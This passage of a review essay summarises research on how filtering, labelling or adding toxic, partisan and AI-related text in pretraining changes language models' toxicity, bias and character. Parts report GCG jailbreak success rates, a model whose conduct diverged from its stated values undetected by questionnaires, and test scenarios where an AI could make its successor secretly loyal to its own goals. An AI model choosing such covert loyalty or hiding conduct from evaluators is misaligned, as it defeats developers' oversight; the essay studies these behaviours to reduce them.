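The team measured bias with pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so an unbiased model scores 50. Deleting the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Deleting harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias nearly as much. Rewriting slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little.

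The version without the harmless sentences is important because better models tend to score as more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 between performance and bias across nine models of this type. A filter could therefore seem to reduce bias just by making a model learn less. Deleting the harmless sentences reduced performance as much as deleting the toxic ones, so the drop in bias must have come from losing the toxic sentences in particular.

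Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have brought the larger model's biases into the corpus. A simpler possibility, which the experiment does not rule out, is that the rewriting preserved stereotypes already in the text. The model had instructions to keep each sentence's meaning, and a contemptuous claim about a group is still a stereotype when phrased politely. If this is the cause, the harm comes from the claims in hostile text, and rewording them will not remove it.

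The evidence is limited because the models fill in missing words instead of writing text, and tests of this kind predict only loosely how a system will treat people in practice. The team reports the results as curves, without exact figures, and did not repeat this experiment with several random seeds, as it did with another. Forum text may also affect models differently than subtitles and children's books do.

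These results are compatible with the audits, including Stranisci and Hardmeier's, in which harm filters left vulnerable groups less represented. The two kinds of study measure different things, and one filter can have both effects. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about a minority, 100 of them hostile, and a filter removes 80 of the hostile sentences and 120 of the harmless ones. The hostile share falls from 10% to 2.5%, so the model learns fewer stereotypes. The group also loses a fifth of its mentions, so the model learns less about it.

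A stereotype test will not detect the second effect and may even give the model a better score because of it. A model with no information about a group favors each sentence in a pair about equally often, so it scores close to the ideal 50. To judge whether a filter has treated a group fairly, developers would also need to measure how well the model predicts what members of that group write.

### Adding posts from 4chan

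In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumption that a less toxic base model makes a less toxic assistant. Earlier research had found that post-training tends to bypass the parts of a model that produce toxic text without removing them. The Harvard team reasoned that a model with a clearer concept of toxicity might be easier to steer away from toxic text.

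The argument depends on how models represent concepts. At each step, a model's activations are a list of numbers that can be thought of as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and moving the activations along one direction also moves them along others.

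Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its overlap with the concept closest to it:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other concept *j*

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are vectors of length 1 in the concepts' directions. Their product is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they lie on the same line. Three concepts spread evenly over a plane are 60 degrees apart, so each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 10 degrees apart, their entanglement rises to 0.98, while that of the third can fall to 0.17.

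Detoxification affects other concepts less when they overlap less with toxicity. For example, if toxicity and medicine had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also move them 8 units away from medicine. With an overlap of 0.17, it would move them 1.7 units away from medicine.

The team first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. With *N* features and *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement cannot be lower than

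√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*))

which is 0.43 in this case. The features came from three simple sources of artificial text, and the team varied how much text one source supplied. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As it supplied more text, their entanglement fell towards the average of the other features, about 0.8. Toxicity in a heavily filtered corpus might resemble the rare source.

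For the main experiment, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model from Ai2, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The team trained two models on each mixture.

Adding 4chan text had little effect on general knowledge. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, the MMLU score rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. All of these scores are only a little better than guessing. The average over eight other tests barely changed. The models got steadily better at identifying toxic text as the 4chan share grew, which agrees with the results of Longpre and colleagues.

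To test whether training on 4chan text led a model to represent toxicity more clearly, the team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that label text as toxic or harmless using only the model's activations. They trained one probe for each of Olmo-1B's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, on 8,960 statements from ToxiGen. The probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher for the model with 25% 4chan text in its training data than for the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18).

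That is a small gain, but average probe accuracy may matter less than accuracy on the best heads, because steering changes only a few heads. The model trained with 4chan text had more heads with very accurate probes. The paper does not report entanglement for the full-sized models, so the link to the toy experiment is partly an analogy.

### Detoxifying the models

Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Their main method, steering, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity each time the model generates a token. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised finetuning on sample responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one.

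The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' continuations on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts were ToxiGen statements and Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings from the web. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
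|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

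Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 16.3 with very little increase in loss, while the clean model's score fell only from 41.4 to 36.3. After supervised finetuning, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic than the clean model.

Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but it made the 4chan model worse at predicting text. Its loss rose to 3.23, which means that the average probability it gave the right next token fell from 7.3% to 4.0%. A model that writes less coherently may also write fewer coherent insults, so part of the drop in toxicity could come from worse writing.

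Comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer. The clean model had a loss of 2.88 under strong steering, and the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 under medium steering. At these settings, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but had no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it scored 14.3 against 13.3. The 4chan model's advantage under steering is therefore much better established for statements about minorities than for toxic output in general.

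The DPO results are more convincing. The 4chan model was much less toxic on both sets of prompts, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. DPO is also closer than steering to how developers make real assistants. Adding even 5% 4chan text helped, with scores of 33.9 on ToxiGen and 19.9 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Adding more 4chan text did not always reduce toxicity further. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, although it stayed below the clean model's level. Under DPO, 10% and 15% gave similar results and 20% was worse. Li and colleagues call 25% an exaggerated amount that they do not recommend, and say developers should find the right share by experiment.

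The team also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful text. Without steering, the attacks succeeded on 80% of 200 test requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

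### Whether toxicity was the cause

The 4chan posts added toxicity, but they also added slang, replies and disputes, which are rare in C4. Any large collection of informal discussion about ethnic and sexual minorities might have taught the model more about how people talk about them. The experiment had no version with the same amount of text from a civil forum, so the effect of toxicity can't be separated from the effect of informal discussion. Adding that version would take little compute, since each model trained in less than 12 hours on 16 processors.

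The amount of training text also grew with the share of 4chan posts. At 10%, the model trained on roughly a ninth more text than the clean one. The check with equal numbers of tokens covered only MMLU, not detoxification. Extra training is still unlikely to explain the main result, because the 4chan model was not better overall. It predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the clean model.

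The removal experiment by Welbl and colleagues offers some independent support, though it didn't involve forum text. They trained a toxicity classifier on the activations of their own models. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the strictly filtered one. This fits the Harvard team's theory, which predicts that removing toxic text from the training data makes a model's concept of toxicity less distinct. But the filter removed 78% of the documents and made the model worse in general, which could also explain the drop.

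Both datasets in the comparison were also unusual, since C4 is cleaner than most web text and the "politically incorrect" board is far more hostile than most forums. 4chan posts have a recognisable style, so a model might learn a single direction for "writing like 4chan", which would be easy to find and suppress. On an ordinary forum, people who post insults also give good advice in much the same style, so a model trained on those threads might not learn a direction that is as easy to separate. Developers therefore cannot infer from these results what happens when a filter keeps the rude threads from an ordinary forum, such as one about home repair.

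Perspective scored every output, and its scores are especially unreliable for detoxified models. Welbl and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged identity terms more often as detoxification got stronger. The ToxiGen prompts all concern minorities, so a steered model could lower its score by changing the subject, as models did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Human raters could have checked for this, but Li and colleagues report no human ratings of the output. Other teams won't be able to repeat the measurements with Perspective once it closes.

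Finally, the models were small and trained on little text. A larger model has more dimensions to separate concepts, so it may need a smaller share of toxic text to form a clear concept of toxicity. It may also get enough toxic text from an ordinary filtered corpus, and then adding more would not help. Modern assistants go through far more post-training than these models did, which could shrink or enlarge the difference.

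### Related findings since 2025

Several later papers bear on the Harvard result, but none repeats the experiment with text from a civil forum. The clearest contrary evidence comes from *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which describes a way to keep a model from learning toxicity during training. The method estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect. Models trained this way produced output up to 10 times less toxic than an untreated model's, and up to three times less toxic than that of models treated with methods such as DPO. Preventing a model from learning toxicity can therefore work better than correcting it afterwards. But the comparison did not include a model trained on extra toxic text before DPO, so both findings can be right.

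*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering works very well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Models pretrained on a corpus without text related to biological threats lacked that knowledge even after people tampered with them. The paper contrasts this with toxicity filtering, citing Li and colleagues and *Safety Pretraining* for the finding that models from filtered corpora were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. Li and colleagues' evidence for this is the gap of 15 requests under strong steering, which only weakly supports a general rule.

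The contrast is still plausible, because a corpus filter can keep out rare knowledge much more thoroughly than rudeness. If the filter has removed the facts behind a dangerous procedure, someone who wants the model to explain it has to supply them, and they may be hard to find. An insult needs only a few common words and a contemptuous tone, which a model can pick up from novels, news reports or a short prompt.

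Even when a filter makes a base model safer, later training can undo some of the gain. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found this with image generators, whose rate of unsafe pictures rose again after fine-tuning on safe images alone. The same may not hold for language models after a toxicity filter, and a developer would have to test the finished assistant to find out.

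## Experiments on opinions and character

Toxicity scores measure only one part of a model's character. A model can be polite and still lean towards one political party or recommend dishonest plans. A tendency in tone, opinion or conduct counts as character only if it stays fairly stable when researchers change the wording or subject of the prompts. Sneering at beginners across hundreds of unrelated questions would count, unlike a single insult after heavy provocation.

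Most of the experiments below trained an existing model further on one kind of text, or changed the amount of text about one topic in the corpus. None removed hostile threads from a full corpus and then measured the character of the finished assistant, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to forum filtering.

### Questionnaires, scenarios and judged conversations

The easiest way to measure character is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. TRAIT, a test used in two of the studies below, instead describes situations and offers four responses to each. In one item, the model is asked whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business in revenge. Choosing to hack the business or spread rumours about it counts towards a psychopathy score, but choosing to talk to its owner does not. Safety researchers use similar tests in which the model chooses between a trustworthy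 action and a harmful one.

People or a second model can also judge a model's free responses. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring AI personality, compares pairs of responses for traits such as politeness and wordiness. Judging free responses is closer to how people use assistants, but it costs more and the results depend on the judges' standards.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret when a model is weak. Researchers usually present the options in both orders and average the results, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50% on a two-option test. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the model was too weak to take the test.

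A model's answers about itself may also differ from its conduct. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an invented job. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI clerks who assign crews to trading runs. The clerks follow a charter that shares work fairly and ignores cost. The team then trained the model on 8,192 sample assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest one later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

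Changing just 164 of the samples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice lowered that figure to 13%. But in conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so a questionnaire about its values would not have detected the change in its behaviour.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on political text changes a model's political leaning. They collected left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news, and posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit communities. They removed posts that a classifier marked as likely hate speech, then further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each of the six sets.

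The team measured the models' politics with the political compass test, which has 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". The test gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the team compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 generated replies, and another model classified whether they agreed with the statement.

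The models generally moved towards the politics of the new text they were trained on. Most shifts were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, the largest shift. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa further than news did on the social scale (1.60 points against 0.64), while news moved it further on the economic scale (0.90 against 0.61). Training on more text, or for longer, did not push the model to either extreme.

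Feng and colleagues acknowledge complaints about the test's vague statements, unclear scoring, libertarian bias and focus on Western debates. Shifts in a model's score are more informative than the score itself, because each model took the same test before and after training.

The added text also affected how well RoBERTa classified other text. The team trained each version on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 and the version trained on right-leaning posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored higher, 86.9 to 85.1. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against dominant groups, but the right-leaning Reddit version did worst of the four partisan versions on hate speech against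 men.

The versions tended to flag less misinformation when it came from sources that shared their political leaning. Both left-leaning versions labeled as true a claim by Bernie Sanders that fact-checkers had rated false, and both right-leaning versions did the same with one by Donald Trump. Overall accuracy also fell, from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa to 87.8% for the version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts and 86.0% for the one trained on right-leaning posts.

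The team had already removed likely hate speech, so these results suggest that a filter could shift a model's opinions by removing more civil posts from one political side than from the other, even if each removal looks harmless. The shift would probably be smaller than in this experiment, which trained the models on only one kind of text for up to 20 passes. In a full corpus, political threads are a small part of the roughly 10% that is discussion.

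Feng and colleagues also combined the predictions of their partisan models, which raised accuracy at detecting misinformation to 90.9%, from 88.6% for the best single one. They see this as a benefit of including several political perspectives. But combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, and the comparison did not include a combination of non-partisan models.

### Short, popular and sensational posts

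In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues trained four finished assistants further on posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk in two ways, one of which covered posts that were short (under 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes). The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, reposts, replies or quotes.

The other definition covered sensational posts, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims. GPT-4o mini separated these from higher-quality posts, and agreed with human judges 76% of the time. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. After training on the posts, every model received brief instruction training on 5,000 examples.

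The table shows results for short, popular posts. Reasoning is the percentage of correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, when the model works step by step. The trait scores come from TRAIT and run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Reasoning, control | Reasoning, junk | Agreeableness, control | Agreeableness, junk | Psychopathy, original | Psychopathy, control | Psychopathy, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
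| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 81.8 | 79.2 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Reasoning got worse in all four models. The team found that most of Llama's wrong answers skipped some or all of the reasoning. This may be partly a matter of style, since a model trained on very short posts learns to write briefly. But posts chosen only for popularity lowered Llama's reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with their control, while posts chosen only for being short lowered it by 10.

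The finding about popularity is a reason to doubt filters that use votes as a sign of quality, but it does not show that Dolma's vote-based rule for Reddit comments was harmful. The popular posts were in the top 3% on Twitter, where a joke or an angry slogan can spread far beyond its author's followers. A Reddit comment needed a margin of only three upvotes to stay in Dolma.

The evidence on character is weaker. Psychopathy rose sharply only in Llama, and half of that rise also occurred with the control posts. Training on these long posts, which nobody had liked, raised Llama's score from 2.2 to 39.7. The other three models stayed at or below 12.2. Agreeableness changed most consistently, falling in every model, though by less than 3 points in all but Llama.

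Sensational posts had the opposite effect, raising agreeableness in all four models by 1.6 to 11.4 points. Yet the difference in toxicity between these posts and their controls (average scores of 0.054 and 0.017) was larger than the difference between the short, popular posts and their controls (0.052 and 0.031). If toxic language caused the fall in agreeableness, sensational posts should have lowered it too. Xing and colleagues treat toxicity as only one possible cause, and their results give little reason to think it was the main one.

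### Writing about AI systems

The strongest evidence that training data can affect how a model behaves comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. To test whether models behave badly partly because so much writing about AI describes it behaving badly, they compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

One model was trained on an ordinary web corpus. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and unfavourable descriptions of other intelligent non-humans. This filtering affected about 9% of documents. The other two models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. One set of these documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the other described AI systems behaving well and explained why the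 systems had rejected the alternative.

The team tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

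| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing discussion of AI. A likely reason is that the filter removed descriptions of good conduct as well as bad, leaving the model with few examples of any kind to follow. The added documents showed a tempting option being rejected, with reasons. They also closely matched the test, averaging about 2,800 documents for each scenario they covered.

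That close match probably explains much of the effect. When the team instead added fiction about virtuous AI characters late in pretraining, the results were much worse. The improvement on the other 1,503 scenarios shows that the model did more than memorise answers, but those scenarios involve similar subjects, such as deception and the pursuit of power. The added documents barely changed the model's scores on the five general personality traits in TRAIT.

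The benefit of filtering is less certain than the benefit of the good examples. The model trained on the ordinary corpus scored 45%, close to the 50% that a model would score if it ignored the questions. It also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. Part of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore reflect how the models handled the test format. A score of 9% is much harder to explain that way, because a model has to recognise the better action in most scenarios to score that low.

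The good examples lowered the finished models' average score on seven tests of knowledge and skill by 2 to 4 percentage points. The team trained each model only once, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

### What survives post-training

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives one reason to expect these effects to last. On this view, post-training forms an assistant's character by combining personas that the model learned during pretraining. If so, the pretraining corpus limits which characters post-training can produce.

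Tice and colleagues tested this by giving all four models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million sample conversations and then on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Afterwards, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the harmful action in 35% of the scenarios covered by the documents, compared with 31% for the filtered model and 13% for the model with good examples. The advantage from filtering shrank from 14 percentage points to 4, while the advantage from good examples shrank from 36 points to 22.

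The finished model trained with documents about bad conduct chose the harmful action in 27% of the scenarios, less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. This resembles the 4chan experiment, in which extra toxic text made the finished model less toxic. But when the team added these documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished models chose the harmful action in 45% to 46% of the scenarios.

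More extensive post-training might also have reduced the differences. The finished 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 chose the harmful action in 15% of the same scenarios, even though Ai2 trained it without these documents. Post-training removed most of the differences between Tice and colleagues' models on TRAIT's three undesirable traits, which include psychopathy. A change in the corpus may therefore have a lasting effect on high-stakes choices but little effect on general personality.

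Xing and colleagues tried to use more instruction training to undo the harm from training on short, popular posts. They increased the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts. Llama's reasoning score still ended 17.3 points below the original model's, compared with 20 points below after 5,000 examples. Training on the control posts also lowered the score by about 5 points, so the short, popular posts did not cause all of the 20-point drop.

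This is weak evidence that junk in a pretraining corpus would do permanent harm. The models had already gone through full post-training before the team trained them on the posts, whereas developers normally do post-training last and on a much larger scale. The team reports how far reasoning, work with long texts and refusal of harmful requests recovered, but not whether the trait scores did.

Other teams have reached different results on how long such effects last. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which documents about a model's intended values improved its conduct even after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful responses. They also cite work at OpenAI in which similar effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length. Their own results suggest that whether the effects last depends on whether post-training contradicts the earlier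 text, since 164 conflicting examples outweighed 190 million tokens of it.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions in a base model's activations that correspond to traits, then used them to steer the finished version of Olmo 3. A flattery direction from very early in pretraining, after 210 billion tokens, raised the finished model's flattery score by 16 points. Post-training had therefore not erased the model's internal representation of flattery, but this does not show that the finished model would flatter anyone without steering.

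Post-training may not make a rude model polite. *Feedback Forensics* examined three datasets of human preferences between responses, the kind developers use in post-training. People favoured politeness in two of them but not noticeably in the third. A model post-trained on the third might keep more of the tone of its pretraining corpus.

### Whether forums teach contempt or how to answer it

A model trained on hostile threads might learn that people answer simple questions with sneers, and later training might not fully stop it from doing the same. Or it might learn how people object to an insult, defend a beginner, admit a mistake or calm a quarrel, which would help it deal with rude users.

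The best evidence that training on forum text makes models contemptuous is that base models became more toxic when researchers added 4chan posts to their training data. Models also became less agreeable after training on popular tweets, which is consistent with this, but training on sensational tweets made them more agreeable.

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained Llama 3 8B further on different parts of *The Pile*, using about 69 million tokens from each source, and gave it a 1,000-item personality questionnaire. Agreeableness, scored from 1 to 5, fell from 3.07 to 2.88 after training on text from StackExchange and the code site GitHub. The researchers attribute the fall to the blunt, corrective tone of technical forums.

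Their other results do not support that explanation. Hacker News combined with GitHub gave an agreeableness score of 3.11, and a mixture of StackExchange, Hacker News and business emails gave 3.08. Court documents lowered agreeableness slightly more than StackExchange and GitHub did, to 2.86. With only about 200 items per trait and widely varying answers, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

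The argument that forums teach models how to answer contempt rests partly on the 4chan experiment, in which training on toxic text made models easier to detoxify. Tice and colleagues see a parallel with their own results, because their most useful documents showed an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it. A thread in which someone insults a beginner and another member calmly objects has the same structure.

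However, another of their results suggests that the bad examples on the ordinary web were unnecessary. When the team removed most discussion of AI and then added the documents about good conduct, the base model chose the harmful action in 4% of scenarios, compared with 9% when the team kept that discussion. After post-training, the two models behaved about equally well. By analogy, the useful part of a hostile thread may be the reply that deals with the insult, and unanswered insults may add little.

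In *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, Norlund and Stenbom (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on all of Flashback, without filtering it. Flashback is a large forum known for both ordinary discussion and controversial subjects. Members often quote the post they are answering, so the team kept the quotations in the training text.

The model learned some of the moderators' habits as well as the members'. It announced so often that it was locking a duplicate thread that the researchers banned words such as "mod" from its output. In a trial with 120 threads, judges found 68% of its replies humanlike and 48% informative, compared with 95% and 83% for replies by real members. The judges also said that the model gave short, direct answers and vented its opinions less than people did. They did not rate hostility, so the trial cannot show whether the model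 had also learned the forum's contempt.

How a developer divides threads could determine what a model learns from them. If the developer splits them into separate posts, as Dolma's developers did, the model sees insults without the objections to them. A filter can make this worse by deleting the objection, as a blocklist could in the thread about Ukrainian refugees. A model trained on what remains could learn contempt but not how people respond to it.

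A direct test would train models on three corpora of whole forum threads. The first would keep every thread, the second would replace hostile threads with civil ones on the same subjects, and the third would keep hostile threads only if someone had answered the hostility well. The models would then receive identical post-training, and people would judge how each assistant treated polite beginners and handled abusive users. If models mainly learn contempt from forums, the assistant trained on civil threads should treat beginners best. If they also learn how people respond to contempt, the assistant trained on the answered threads should handle abuse best.

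## Experiments on alternatives to deletion

A developer who deletes a hostile post also deletes any argument it contains. Researchers have tried to avoid that loss by labelling hostile text, rewriting it politely, or removing single words instead of whole pages. They experimented on mixed corpora, a collection of hate speech and, in one case, medical text, but not on forum threads as such.

### A label in front of the text

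Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, kept toxic text in the corpus and labelled it. They divided the text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API. Their more successful method, INST, adds a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to the start of samples that score 0.5 or more, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" to the start of those that score below 0.1. The other method, MEDA, adds "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1" instead. INST leaves samples with scores in between unlabelled, along with a tenth of those that qualify for a label, so the model also trains on plain text. INST labels 3.7% of samples as toxic and 31.1% as non-toxic.

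The label takes effect in three steps:

1. During training, the label is part of the text, so every later prediction in the sample can depend on it. Insults are common after the toxic label and rare after the non-toxic one, and the model learns both patterns.
2. When someone uses the finished model, a program puts the non-toxic label in front of the prompt.
3. The model continues the combined text. It gives insults a lower probability, because few of them followed that label in training.

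The table shows the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. For the filtered models, the team replaced every sample that scored 0.5 or more with a harmless one.

| Model size | Untreated | Filtered | INST, prompt without label | INST, prompt with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million parameters | 35% | 30% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 34% | 14% |
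| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | 30% | 11% |

The label reduced toxicity much more than filtering did, but only when it was in the prompt. Without it, the INST models were more toxic than the filtered ones. People who download the model can leave the label out, just as they can leave out output filtering. They can also use the toxic label to make the model produce more abuse, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge.

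The filter in this comparison was mild, since only 4.1% of samples scored 0.5 or more. On the smallest model, with less training, a stricter threshold of 0.35 lowered the toxic share from 36% to 23%, but the share was still lower with the label, at 15%.

Labelling had almost no effect on five tests of language and common sense. Filtered models were slightly better than untreated ones at recognising offensive text, although the team had expected filtering to make them worse and labelling to avoid that loss. The smaller models provide only weak evidence, because their scores were mostly between 50 and 57 and guessing gives 50. At 8.3 billion parameters, the untreated model scored 54.7, the filtered model 61.0 and the INST model 61.7. Keeping the toxic text and labelling it therefore had little advantage over filtering on this test.

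The benefit depended on the details of the labels. When the team labelled only 11% of the clean samples instead of 90%, the benefit on one of the small models fell by more than half. Using exact scores such as 0.67 instead of two values removed most of MEDA's benefit. Li and colleagues also compared both methods with their own approach of adding 4chan posts and steering the model afterwards, and report that theirs gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

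### A label for every sentence

One label per 2,000 tokens is too coarse for most threads. The lamp thread is about 1,170 words long, so it would fit in a single sample, and its long, polite FAQ would probably dominate the score. If the score were below 0.1, the model would learn that a "non-toxic post" may include "you moron".

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each sentence with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and put a special token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. To generate text, they gave the model the good token, followed by the prompt if there was one. They then set the probability of both special tokens to zero so that the model could not switch to a bad sentence halfway through its response.

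The team trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens from *The Pile*. The average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the labelled model, which also did slightly better on LAMBADA, a test of last-word prediction. Filtering out whole documents was competitive on toxicity but lowered the LAMBADA score. Training the model to make bad sentences less probable gave the best resistance to hostile prompts but a very poor LAMBADA score.

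The labels worked best when they were present from the start of training. Models that received them only for the last half or the last tenth of training remained clearly more toxic. The protection was also incomplete. In a search for prompts that provoke abuse, the worst prompt drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the labelled one. The labelled model's responses were still getting more toxic when the search ended after ten rounds.

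A simple calculation shows how far such a label depends on the classifier. Let *h* be the share of sentences that are hostile, *d* the share of those that the classifier detects, and *f* the share of civil sentences that it flags by mistake. Among the sentences with the good token, the hostile share is

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

If 20% of sentences are hostile and the classifier detects 90% of them while flagging 5% of the civil ones, 2.6% of the sentences it labels "good" are hostile. A model that imitated those sentences perfectly would be hostile in about 2.6% of its own.

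Tagging text instead of deleting it can keep a whole forum thread together. An insult would get the bad token and a reply objecting to it would get the good one, so the model could learn how people answer abuse without copying the abuse. But if people state a fact only in rude sentences, the model may learn it and still be unlikely to mention it after the good token. No one has measured either effect, and neither team gave its models the post-training that a modern assistant receives. Google has used the idea on a larger scale, however. Korbak and colleagues note that it put control tokens in a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, with good results on toxicity.

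### Rewriting

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, change the hostile text itself. Their method, HSPD, works as follows:

1. A language model with 3 billion parameters receives a hostile text and an instruction to put it into acceptable words.
2. A smaller model, which the team has trained on hate speech, predicts the same next token. Where it gives a word a much higher probability than the larger model does, the program lowers that word's chance of appearing.
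3. The program produces 18 versions, three at each of six settings for randomness.
4. It keeps the version with the best combination of low toxicity and similar meaning.

With equal weights, the score in the last step is

score = ½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity

A model measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest value. Suppose one version is faithful but still sharp, with a similarity of 0.95 and a toxicity of 0.30, and another is bland, with a similarity of 0.80 and a toxicity of 0.02. The first scores 0.825 and the second 0.89, so the program keeps the bland one.

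The team then trained existing models further on 640 rewritten texts. For GPT2-XL, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%, while the best rival methods lowered it to 42%. For Llama 2 7B, it fell from 59% to 16%. MMLU scores dropped by 1.0 points for GPT2-XL, 2.3 for Llama 2 7B and 4.2 for a third model, Falcon-7B. The models' output also became less varied.

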